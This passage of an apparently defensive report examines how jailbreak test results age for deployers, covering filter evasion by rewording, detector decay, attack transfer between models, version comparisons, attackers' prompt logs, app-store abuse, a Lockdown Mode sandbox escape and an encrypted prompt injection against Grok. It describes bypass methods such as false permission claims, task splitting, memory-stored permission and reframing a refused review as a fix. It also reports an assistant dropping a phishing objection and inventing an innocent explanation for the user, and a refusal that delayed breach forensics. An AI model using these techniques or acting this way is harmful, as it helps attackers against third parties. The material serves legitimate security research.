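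OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks' wording, because the November version refused the blocked prompts even when the attached question was only what 1 + 1 makes. Such a safeguard is easy to evade by rewording. When Shen and colleagues reworded the jailbreaks, the best one's success rate rose from 47.7 per cent to as much as 85.7 per cent, and the average rose from 10.3 to as much as 38.8 per cent. They usually needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat the original prompt. Some obscure jailbreaks worked without rewording. In a sample of 129 prompts from smaller families, three still worked more than 80 per cent of the time, two of them from Discord.

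The earliest of the five most effective prompts had been online for over 240 days. A prompt can stay online after it stops working, but the nearly identical results for March and June suggest that many public jailbreaks stayed usable for months.

Providers now seem to block well-known jailbreak prompts more reliably. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks for their leaderboard instead of copying them, because they expected providers to have patched the exact texts but thought the underlying mechanism would still work with new wording. However, an old public jailbreak worked unmodified on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) describes a newer attack that became much less effective on GPT-5.6 Sol after disclosure and model updates, but still worked some of the time.

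### How a detector decays

A classifier that is never updated gets worse at catching jailbreaks as attacks change. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and ran it on the other nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent. The model behind the detector might still have refused some of the jailbreaks it missed.

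Retraining the detector every week recovered nearly all of the loss. When each version wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless queries, the retrained detector missed 0.3 per cent of jailbreaks over the whole period and the unchanged one missed 4.2 per cent. The retraining needed no new human labels. The detector labelled each week's messages itself and trained on those labels, which worked as well as having people label everything. Piet and colleagues attribute this to how slowly jailbreaks change, because a detector can label next week's jailbreaks correctly if they resemble this week's.

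The method depended on how much human-labelled data it started with. With one week of data instead of a month, the detector missed 4.5 per cent of jailbreaks without retraining, 4.4 per cent with monthly retraining and 2.7 per cent with weekly retraining, at a false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent. Retraining on human labels would have kept the misses at 0.2 per cent on either schedule.

The retrained detector also failed against entirely new kinds of attack. When Piet and colleagues tried two automated attacks that didn't appear in their data, it caught only 10 and 14 per cent of the attempts that drew harmful replies. A second method, which looks at a jailbreak's effect instead of its wording, caught 51 and 79 per cent. When a message has drawn a harmful reply, the system replaces the request inside it with ten other harmful requests and checks whether the same surrounding text makes a model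 answer them too. This works only after the first harmful reply, so it helps a defender discover a new attack but does not prevent its first use.

The data also make the problem look easier than it probably is. Providers don't share their traffic, so Piet and colleagues simulated most of the jailbreaks by sampling from a public website in proportion to users' votes. About 3,000 of the 3,900 came from 76 jailbreak texts, each combined with many different requests, so a detector that had learned one of those texts would recognise it each time it recurred. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, but an attacker who did would try to evade it.

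### Why an attack on one model works on another

A deployer's application can become easier to attack even if nobody has studied it or its model, because jailbreaks written for one model often work on others. Shen and colleagues found that five prompts written for ChatGPT succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The best prompts also succeeded 91 to 97 per cent of the time on models from Google and three other developers.

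In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied what makes a jailbreak transfer from one model to another. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 attacks to each of 20 open-weight models from three families. They collected ten replies per attack from each model, and a judge scored each reply from 0 (harmless or useless) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful). An attack's strength on a model was its average score over the ten replies, and it counted as a success if the highest-scoring reply received at least 0.5.

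They measured how similar two models are using only harmless text. For 10,000 harmless prompts, Angell and colleagues listed each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's internal space and compared the lists:

similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models ÷ neighbour pairs found in either model

Two models that group every prompt in the same way score 1, and two that never agree score 0.

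An attack was more likely to transfer from one model to another when it was stronger on the first model and when the two models were more similar. Some dissimilar models also shared weaknesses, but no pair of very similar models had low transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues also trained some models to imitate another model's replies to harmless requests. This made the two models more similar, and attacks then transferred more often, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer.

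They attribute jailbreaks partly to how models represent text, not only to gaps in one provider's safety training. If so, a provider's new version may have the same weaknesses as the last, since it will often represent text in a similar way. Switching to a competitor's model may not help much either if the two models represent text similarly. The experiments covered open-weight models without classifiers, so an attack that also works on a commercial model could still be blocked by a classifier at that model's endpoint.

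### Repairing a defence from a few examples

Since new attacks keep appearing, a provider can try to block each one soon after its first use. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how few examples such a repair needs. Their most effective method had three steps:

1. The defender observes one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak.
2. A language model writes about 1,000 similar attacks of each kind, aimed at different harmful requests.
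3. The defender trains an input classifier on these attacks and on harmless queries.

On three models from that time, the repair cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack by 99.6 per cent on average, and that of variants the classifier had not seen by 93.6 per cent, with little increase in refusals of harmless queries. Much of the reduction came from the generated examples. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was about 12 per cent when the classifier trained only on the original examples and 1.3 per cent when it trained on the generated ones too.

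A persistent attacker may still succeed after the repair. If a technique worked half the time before, a cut of 93.6 per cent would leave a variant with a 3.2 per cent success rate, and 20 independent attempts would have about a 48 per cent chance of at least one success. Peng and colleagues also prepared the variants in advance, so no attacker was studying the repaired classifier to find a way past it. They warn that fast repair may be inadequate on its own where a single harmful output can do great damage.

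Later systems try to automate the repair. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that flags unusual prompts and trains on them. The classifier reached its best performance against each new wave of attacks within 2 to 38 training updates, with a median of 2.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system in commercial use at Sangfor, a Chinese security company that employs some of the researchers. Sangfor's classifier screens messages for its customers' applications. When staff confirm that a new threat got past it, AI agents generate about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the classifier. A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language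 with little training data, and staff took over.

Ming and colleagues tested six successive versions of the classifier on six of these threats. They scored each version from 0 to 100 using F1, which combines the share of harmful messages caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| New threat, in order of repair | Original classifier | Just before its own repair | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
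| Jailbreaks in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Jailbreaks in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Each repair worked well against the threat it targeted but helped little against the next one. Before the classifier was repaired for jailbreaks written in mathematical symbols, five earlier repairs had raised its score on them only from 58.0 to 68.7. A fast repair therefore shortens the period of exposure to a known attack but doesn't make the next attack much harder to find.

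The original classifier sometimes blocked too much. It caught 97.4 per cent of harmful role-play messages but also blocked 66.9 per cent of the harmless ones in the test. After the repair, it caught about the same share of harmful messages and blocked only 1.7 per cent of harmless ones. For a deployer, an update like this would mainly mean fewer complaints from honest users.

The 16 to 24 hours cover only part of the exposure window. Before staff can repair the classifier against a new jailbreak technique, they have to notice it and gather at least 30 examples, and the repaired version then has to pass a release review. The system also handles only single messages and single exchanges, not the long conversations that were so effective in Cisco's tests. An attacker who keeps a technique private, as Anarchy's users did, delays the repair for as long as the technique stays secret.

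### Three versions of Claude

A score can also go out of date when the provider releases a new model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compared Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and 55 subcategories.

All three models faced two kinds of attack. In tree search, an attacking model tries several versions of a request and uses the replies to choose which versions to develop further. In persuasion, the attacking model rewrites the request once, for example by appealing to authority, without seeing any replies. Each Claude model faced 15,652 attempts, one of each kind per request.

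A scoring model flagged replies that looked harmful. Five judge models, each from a different company, then examined them, and Franco counted a success only if at least four judged the reply harmful.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
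| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Attack success fell by about half from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled in Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models. Persuasion attacks account for most of the increase. They need only one message, yet they did nearly as well as tree search against Fable 5.1.

Much of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search came from empty replies. Fable 5 returned nothing on 44 per cent of the attempts, and when it did reply, tree search succeeded almost as often as it did on Opus 4.8. An empty reply protects a deployer as much as a refusal does, but an endpoint that returns nothing this often under attack may also fail some legitimate users. Under persuasion, Fable 5 was much more resistant than Opus 4.8, even among the attempts it answered.

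The models were also weak in different areas. The next table gives success rates for both attacks together in five of the ten categories.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Crime and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Ethical and social harm | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Information and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |

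The differences were larger still in the subcategories. Attacks about developing software exploits succeeded 21.9 per cent of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model. Attacks about psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6 per cent of the time on Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was the most resistant model overall but the least resistant of the three to misinformation attacks, which succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time. A deployer worried about malware would therefore have good reason to choose Fable 5.1 over Opus 4.8, while one running a companionship app might make the opposite choice.

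Fable 5 had the lowest success rate however many judges had to agree, but the order of the other two models varied. Opus 4.8 had a slightly higher rate than Fable 5.1 when one or two judges were enough, but a lower rate when all five had to agree (1.37 per cent, compared with 4.11 per cent for Fable 5.1).

### Whether the model or the attacker changed

Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 using Qwen3-32B as the attacking model, then tested Fable 5.1 some months later using the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Both attackers were versions altered to remove their refusals. A better attacker could have raised the success rate even if Fable 5.1 were no weaker than Fable 5. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* found that more capable models make better attackers.

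Franco gives three reasons to think the attacker does not explain the whole increase. The first is that a stronger attacker should do better by about the same factor in both kinds of attack, whereas the gap between the two Fable models was very large for persuasion and "exactly zero" for tree search among answered attempts. But the study's own results for tree search are 9.74 and 12.07 per cent, so that gap was not zero. It's also unclear why the attacker's strength should matter equally in both. In tree search, a weak attacker can recover from a poor first message by learning from the replies, but in persuasion it has only one try, so better writing may matter more.

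The second reason is that Fable 5.1 resisted better in one area, child safety, where tree search succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10.2 per cent on Fable 5. A stronger attacker should not lower the success rate, so this is better evidence that the model or its safeguards changed, though the scoring model for tree search also changed between rounds. The judges confirmed 93.8 per cent of the replies that the new scorer flagged, compared with 59.9 per cent for Fable 5 under the old one. The new scorer may have been stricter and missed more real jailbreaks, in which case the true rates for Fable 5.1 would be higher than the published ones.

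The third reason is that the two attacking models are close in size and come from the same family. This is weak evidence about their relative skill, because a newer model can be both smaller and better.

The size of the gap is a stronger argument, because the attacker could explain all of it only if Qwen3.8-27B were about 18 times as good at persuasion as its predecessor. Fable 5.1 is therefore probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, but nobody can say by how much until someone attacks Fable 5 with Qwen3.8-27B. Franco likewise defends only the direction of the change. The evidence that Fable 5.1 is weaker than Opus 4.8 is less convincing, because the two performed almost equally under tree search and their order depends on the judging rule. Of the three comparisons, the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 has the best support, because both models faced the same attacker in the same round.

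Changing the attacker is a flaw in the experiment, but real attackers also switch to better models when they can. Of the three figures, only the one for Fable 5.1 comes from a test against the newer attacker. The 2.72 per cent for Fable 5 may therefore already be too low for a deployer that still uses that model, even if it has not changed.

### Other comparisons between versions

Results for other companies' models also improved in some tests and worsened in others. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 and found that ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on the older version, while none were on the newer one. In the other four domains, the number was about the same or higher on Grok 4.5, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on that version.

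The same researchers used no adaptive attacks and found no universal jailbreaks in Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Their test therefore could not distinguish the two models, which differed by a factor of two in Franco's test. Franco also tried fixed disguises, such as encodings and standard role-play texts, on both models, and these succeeded at most 0.17 per cent of the time. A deployer who retests a strong endpoint with a fixed collection of attacks may get a perfect score both before and after an update that made the endpoint much easier to jailbreak through persuasion.

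*JailMeter* (2026) tested eleven published jailbreak methods on twelve Llama and GPT models and found that newer models generally resisted them better, especially within the same model family. But developers can train a new model against methods that are already public, so this result does not show that newer models resist new attacks better.

Comparing only the first and latest versions of a model can also hide a setback that affected deployers of the versions in between. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in AI-written code, measured the gap between how often models' code worked and how often it was also secure. For three Chinese developers, the gap widened in the middle versions before it narrowed.

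None of these comparisons includes Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1. Given how much changed between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, a deployer should not assume that Fable 5.2 has the same strengths or weaknesses as either model.

### How long a result stays usable

How long a test result stays reliable depends on changes to the model and to the attacks. The result stops being reliable as soon as the provider replaces the model, because even a small change in version number can triple the measured attack success rate. If the model stays the same, the result becomes less reliable gradually, then suddenly when someone invents a technique that the test did not include. Sangfor had to deal with 15 new threats in about two months, although many would not matter to any one application.

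For an application that strangers can attack, a small test every month with recent attacks is a reasonable minimum. The research does not support a more exact interval. Some events call for a new test at once:

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The provider releases a new version, or the deployer changes provider | All the harm categories that matter to the application, with adaptive attacks |
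| The provider changes the endpoint's safeguards, as Anthropic did by adding a classifier to Fable 5 | Known attacks, and harmless requests that the change might block |
| Someone publishes a jailbreak for any similar model | That jailbreak and several rewordings |
| The provider announces a fix | The original attack and several rewordings |
| A much stronger open-weight model appears | Adaptive attacks, with the new model as the attacker |
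| The deployer changes the system prompt, documents, tools or settings | The whole application |

A pinned version protects a deployer from unannounced changes to the model, but not from new attacks. It also lets the deployer attack the old and new versions in the same week before switching, with the same requests, attacker and judge. This avoids the main flaw in Franco's comparison of the two Fable models.

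At Franco's rates, 100 persuasion attempts would produce about eight successes against Fable 5.1 and probably none against Fable 5, so even a small test would probably reveal a change that large. Testers should keep the results for each category separate, because an average can stay level while one category improves and another gets worse.

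## Observation of deployed applications and real attackers

Even monthly retesting shows a deployer only how its application responds to attacks that testers choose. Evidence from real use can show which methods attackers rely on, and it includes failures that perfect jailbreak resistance in the model would not have prevented.

### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

In August 2026 Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published an analysis of logs left by people who had used AI for hacking, fraud and similar work. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor record what their users type. Some attackers had exposed these records online by mistake, as Axios reported in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos studied them alongside the attackers' configuration files and the software they had built.

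It found no sophisticated encodings or similar tricks. Most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. The methods that worked included:

- claiming to own the target
- describing the work as a hacking contest or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws
- splitting a risky job into harmless-looking parts across several sessions
- storing a claim of permission in the assistant's long-term memory, so that it applied to every later session
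- describing each step in neutral words

One operator wanted to email tens of millions of people about an update to their "account". The assistant objected that many of them had no such account, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed that the addresses came from his website, which once had about 50 million users. The assistant withdrew its objection and invented an innocent reason why the data files carried other companies' names.

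The assistant had recognised the problem but could not check the claim, and a truthful owner could have typed the same words. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that models also have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. More refusal training would stop some liars but also obstruct honest users. Talos complains that a model's refusal to analyse forensic data delayed the response to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

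Checking who the user is avoids some of this trade-off. Anthropic now routes riskier security work through a programme for verified defenders, a safeguard that testing the model alone doesn't measure.

Some refusals held. One assistant would not run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and it declined to build a form for stealing passwords. In other conversations, the same operator only had to say "it's my own site" for an attack to start.

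Other refusals came too late or made little difference. A person building a tool to flood servers with traffic had the basic software before the model began refusing. Another attacker, blocked by one model, switched to an uncensored one. The resulting agent broke into several apps and copied one app's database of more than 1,300 users. Better jailbreak resistance in the first model would only have made this attacker switch sooner. In a third case, someone installed cryptocurrency-mining software through file-sharing programs with default or weak passwords. The recovered conversations don't show that AI helped to build or install it.

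These logs are good evidence that attackers can succeed without elaborate jailbreaks, but they don't show how often models comply. Talos doesn't report the number of logs or a success rate. Its sample consists of people careless enough to expose their files, and it may miss attackers whom a model refused at once, because they may have had nothing to expose. Some of the users may have had permission for what they did. Talos judged that one bug-bounty hunter was probably legitimate, but often could not tell whether a user was. Cisco also has the same commercial interest here as in its tests of models.

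Tests built on ciphers and encodings would have missed most of what these attackers did. The persuasion attacks in Franco's study are closer to the attackers' methods, since some appeal to authority. Kumar and Maple's long programming jobs resemble the task splitting that Talos observed.

Most of the harm in the logs fell on third parties, because the attackers used general coding assistants rather than another company's chatbot. But Axios reports that some of the attackers appeared to be using stolen company AI accounts and access keys. A deployer whose key is stolen may have to pay for the attacker's use of the model, even if the model resists jailbreaks well.

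### What providers count

Providers can observe far more misuse than Talos can, but their published counts rarely concern jailbreaks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches each of 13,873 recorded actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Of these accounts, 560 had used Claude to develop malware and 54 to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. About 80 per cent had used Claude Code, so a test limited to chat would miss the setting in which most of them worked.

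Guru and colleagues count what people used Claude for, but not how people got past its safeguards or whether they had to. A request to find and copy files may look harmless by itself, so it may not require a jailbreak. The researchers also chose accounts that had enough detail to classify, so the group isn't a random sample of misuse and doesn't include every banned account.

The share of accounts rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the period to 56.1 per cent in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise. The rating also adds together the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score highly without a successful attack.

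Anthropic's next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the operations involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model was an attempt at distillation, which is training another model on Claude's replies.

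This is weak evidence that Fable's safeguards worked better. Fable 5 came out only in June, and Anthropic suspended access to it for part of that month. The older models had been available for much longer, and attackers may have preferred cheaper models. Anthropic could also report only the operations it detected.

Other providers describe similar methods. Google Cloud reported in 2026 that attackers often ask Gemini to act as a security expert. One group used this framing to look for flaws in internet router software. Even if all providers published counts of jailbreaks, the counts would be difficult to compare because, according to Anthropic, there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

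### What a study of 807,207 applications tested

*Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, examined applications instead of attackers. The researchers collected descriptions and other public data on 807,207 applications from four online stores: OpenAI's GPT Store, Coze, AgentBuilder and Poe. These applications consist mostly of a system prompt and optional tools on top of someone else's model. For the attacks, the researchers chose the 50 most popular applications in each store and were able to test 199.

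They were interested in capability abuse, which means making an application do something its developer did not intend. They divide it into three kinds:

- *Capability downgrade* makes an application do its own job badly, as when a fraudster gets an automated auditor to approve a theft.
- *Capability upgrade* makes it do another application's job, as when a translation tool writes computer code.
- *Capability jailbreak* gets past both the developer's limits and the underlying model's safeguards.

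Zhang and colleagues tested the first kind on six open models and the other two kinds on the applications themselves. In the tests on the models, misleading text inserted into the input caused errors in 24 to 36 per cent of cases.

| Store | Applications tested | Did tasks from at least 15 categories | Completed a malicious task when asked plainly | Completed a malicious task under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
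| GPT Store | 50 | 49 | 0 | 46 |
| Coze | 50 | 35 | 13 | 47 |
| AgentBuilder | 49 | 33 | 0 | 47 |
| Poe | 50 | 27 | 4 | 38 |
| Total | 199 | 144 | 17 | 178 |

In the study, 178 of the 199 popular applications tested (89.45 per cent) completed at least one malicious task under attack. The 199 accounted for at least 46 per cent of user activity in each store, so the result matters to many users. It does not show that 89 per cent of the 807,207 applications are vulnerable, or that anyone had abused the 178.

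The figure is also a rate per application, not per attempt. Zhang and colleagues tried several attack prompts and counted an application as resistant only if it refused three times in a row. With five prompts and three tries each, an application could face 15 attempts. If each had an independent 14 per cent chance of success, about 90 per cent of applications would fail at least once. The threshold for failure was also lower than the study's definition of a capability jailbreak, which requires that attackers can make the application perform any task they choose.

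A more resistant model would have prevented many of these failures. All the GPT Store applications used the same underlying model, and Zhang and colleagues report that 60 per cent of them were vulnerable to the same attack prompt and no other. If OpenAI had blocked that prompt, the number of vulnerable applications in its store would have dropped from 46 to about 16. But the researchers suspected that developers' own system prompts had weakened the model's refusals in some of the 17 applications that obeyed plain malicious requests. They confirmed on test applications that an instruction never to refuse a user could do this.

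Jailbreak resistance would not have helped with capability upgrade, in which users get an application to perform tasks outside its purpose, because the extra tasks were harmless. In early 2025, for example, users of the social network Rednote got its new translation feature to perform unrelated tasks. The deployer pays for the model's work on such tasks.

When the researchers added explicit limits to system prompts, applications carried out between 5.3 and 80 per cent fewer out-of-scope tasks. Fixed workflows also worked well against this kind of abuse. For example, one application that only administered an IQ test gave users little opportunity to ask for anything else.

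The study also found that 117 of 258 AgentBuilder applications connected to a map service did not need it, including one for divorce counselling. The store had added the connection by default, and developers had probably forgotten to remove it. An unneeded map connection is unlikely to do much damage, but the same oversight with a payment tool could be expensive.

An earlier survey, *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2024), found a much lower figure. It collected 786,036 applications from six stores and identified 15,996, about 2 per cent, that generated harmful content. The two percentages do not conflict, because the survey screened a huge collection, whereas Zhang and colleagues repeatedly attacked a small number of popular applications.

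Both studies used applications from 2024, and the models behind them have changed since. Zhang and colleagues also tested only public applications. They expect internal company tools built the same way to have similar weaknesses, but did not check.

### A software flaw in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive information. OpenAI offered it to large organisations first and extended it to personal accounts in June 2026, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). The setting limits connections to the outside world, so a prompt injection has fewer ways to send a user's data to an attacker. Willison (2026) approved of the design because the limits do not depend on an AI system's judgement, which an attacker might subvert.

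In November 2026 the security company Check Point disclosed a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can display a small web page inside a conversation, in a sandbox that is supposed to keep the page from contacting other sites without the user's consent. Check Point found that a pop-up window opened from the page could escape the sandbox. An attacker could use this to steal chats or show the user a fake software update, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). In the desktop application, stealing chats required no click.

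OpenAI had fixed the flaw on 18 September, 48 days before The Hacker News reported it. The article names no victims.

The flaw was an ordinary programming mistake of a kind that also occurs in web applications without AI. An attacker could deliver the attack through a shared chat that already contained the harmful page, so the model might have had nothing to refuse. OpenAI had warned that Lockdown Mode could not guarantee that data would not leak, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*.

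A week earlier, another company, Parameter Labs, had disclosed a second flaw in the same display feature. It let an attacker take over a victim's account if the victim opened a shared chat and clicked once. In March 2026, Check Point's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* had described a third flaw. The isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code had an unintended connection to the internet, and a single malicious prompt could leak messages and files through it. A jailbreak score for the model would not have revealed any of these flaws.

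### Prompt injection in Grok

In August 2026, the security company Adversa AI demonstrated an attack on xAI's chatbot Grok in *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026). A user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains encrypted instructions from an attacker. Grok decrypts the instructions and follows them, sending the attacker the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and prompts from the conversation. Adversa AI withheld the working attack text.

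The encryption hides the instructions from any filter that scans the page without decrypting it. The attack resembles the one in Ball and colleagues' proof but needs no time-lock puzzle, because the page supplies everything needed to decrypt the instructions.

Adversa told xAI about the attack on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and Adversa could still reproduce the attack on 19 August, 11 weeks later. Without a fix from the vendor, deployers of a similar assistant could have protected themselves only by restricting what it reads or where it can send data.

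Adversa reported a demonstration and named no victims, but some coverage described the case as a theft. The OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, treats the demonstration as directly linked to harm. The entry also lists passwords among the leaked data, although Adversa's account does not mention them. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that a separate attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot had extracted a password that week, so the entry may have combined the two attacks. Anyone who counts entries in such a monitor could mistake demonstrations for attacks on real users.

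Refusal training aimed at dangerous requests would not have helped, because the user asked for a summary. Making the model warier of instructions in web pages might have helped. Adversa AI acknowledges that models sometimes decline to run the decryption. It also used the technique as a jailbreak on Google's Gemini. The success rate there fell sharply over the summer, and Adversa AI could not determine why.

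Adversa nevertheless argues that the fix belongs in the system around the model. Grok could open a web address containing private data without asking the user, and a confirmation step would have interrupted the theft. Adversa sells a product that blocks such sequences of actions, but its advice agrees with the National Cyber Security Centre's and can be followed without buying anything.

### Sorting the failures by cause

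Some of these failures have more than one cause. Grok's began with a prompt injection, but excess permission turned it into a leak.

| Case | Main cause | Evidence of harm | Would better jailbreak resistance have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims of permission in the Talos logs | Jailbreak | Real attacks, some with victims | Sometimes, but it would also block honest users |
| Attacker who switched to an uncensored model | No jailbreak needed after the switch | Copied data on over 1,300 users | No |
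| 178 applications that completed a malicious task | Jailbreak in most cases | Researchers' test | Often |
| 117 applications with an unneeded map connection | Excess permission | None reported | No |
| Grok data leak | Prompt injection, then excess permission | Demonstration | No, though resistance to prompt injection might have |
| Lockdown Mode bypass | Ordinary software flaw | Demonstration | No |
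| ChatGPT account takeover | Ordinary software flaw | Demonstration | No |

Counting the rows would not show how common each cause is. Security companies choose what to investigate, and a new kind of attack gets more attention than a familiar one. Organisations may also keep incidents private, especially embarrassing ones they have no legal duty to report.

Failed attempts are even harder to count. If investigators find 90 successful jailbreaks, the safeguards may have stopped 10 others or 100,000. Talos's finding that refusals gave little protection therefore applies only to the attackers in its logs, and the same safeguards may have deterred many more.

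A deployer can collect better evidence about its own application by logging both blocked and successful attempts and recording the cause of each loss. Biasini also recommends logging what AI agents do on a company's network. The deployer could use these records to estimate how much a more resistant model would reduce its losses. If jailbreaks caused 30 per cent of those losses, a model on which they succeeded half as often would cut the total by about 15 per cent, assuming that attackers did not try more often or switch methods. The 70 per cent of losses with other causes would remain even if nobody could jailbreak the model.

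## Case report: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

A deployer can also lose money because the model becomes unavailable. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and the US government responded with an order that led Anthropic to switch the model off for every customer. The model had been generally available for just over three days, and it stayed off for more than 18 days.

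### From release to return

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
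| 26 June | The department allows selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms to follow |

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on the evening of 11 June. At least five other companies contacted the administration that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A company source said that the government called at 1 pm Washington time on 12 June and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat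 that it did not describe. Anthropic received the written order at 5.21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

The order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

The law firm Mayer Brown called the step unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department had previously advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to bring such access under export controls. If the department extended its reasoning, a deployer that sells AI-driven cloud products to foreign customers could face the same treatment, especially if it sells security tools.

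### What the bypass achieved

Amazon's report is not public. Anthropic gave a copy to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. By her account, the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but agreed when they asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches.

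Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. But a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses in someone else's software, as Kahn noted in *‘Fix this code’* (2026).

Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

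These results are good evidence that Amazon's findings gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence of what the technique could do on other code, because known and planted flaws may be easier to find than the ones an attacker would most want. Anthropic's announcement gives no results for the same request on harder code. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that made a similar comparison with other models. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report, so their letter adds little evidence about what Amazon found.

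### The officials' case

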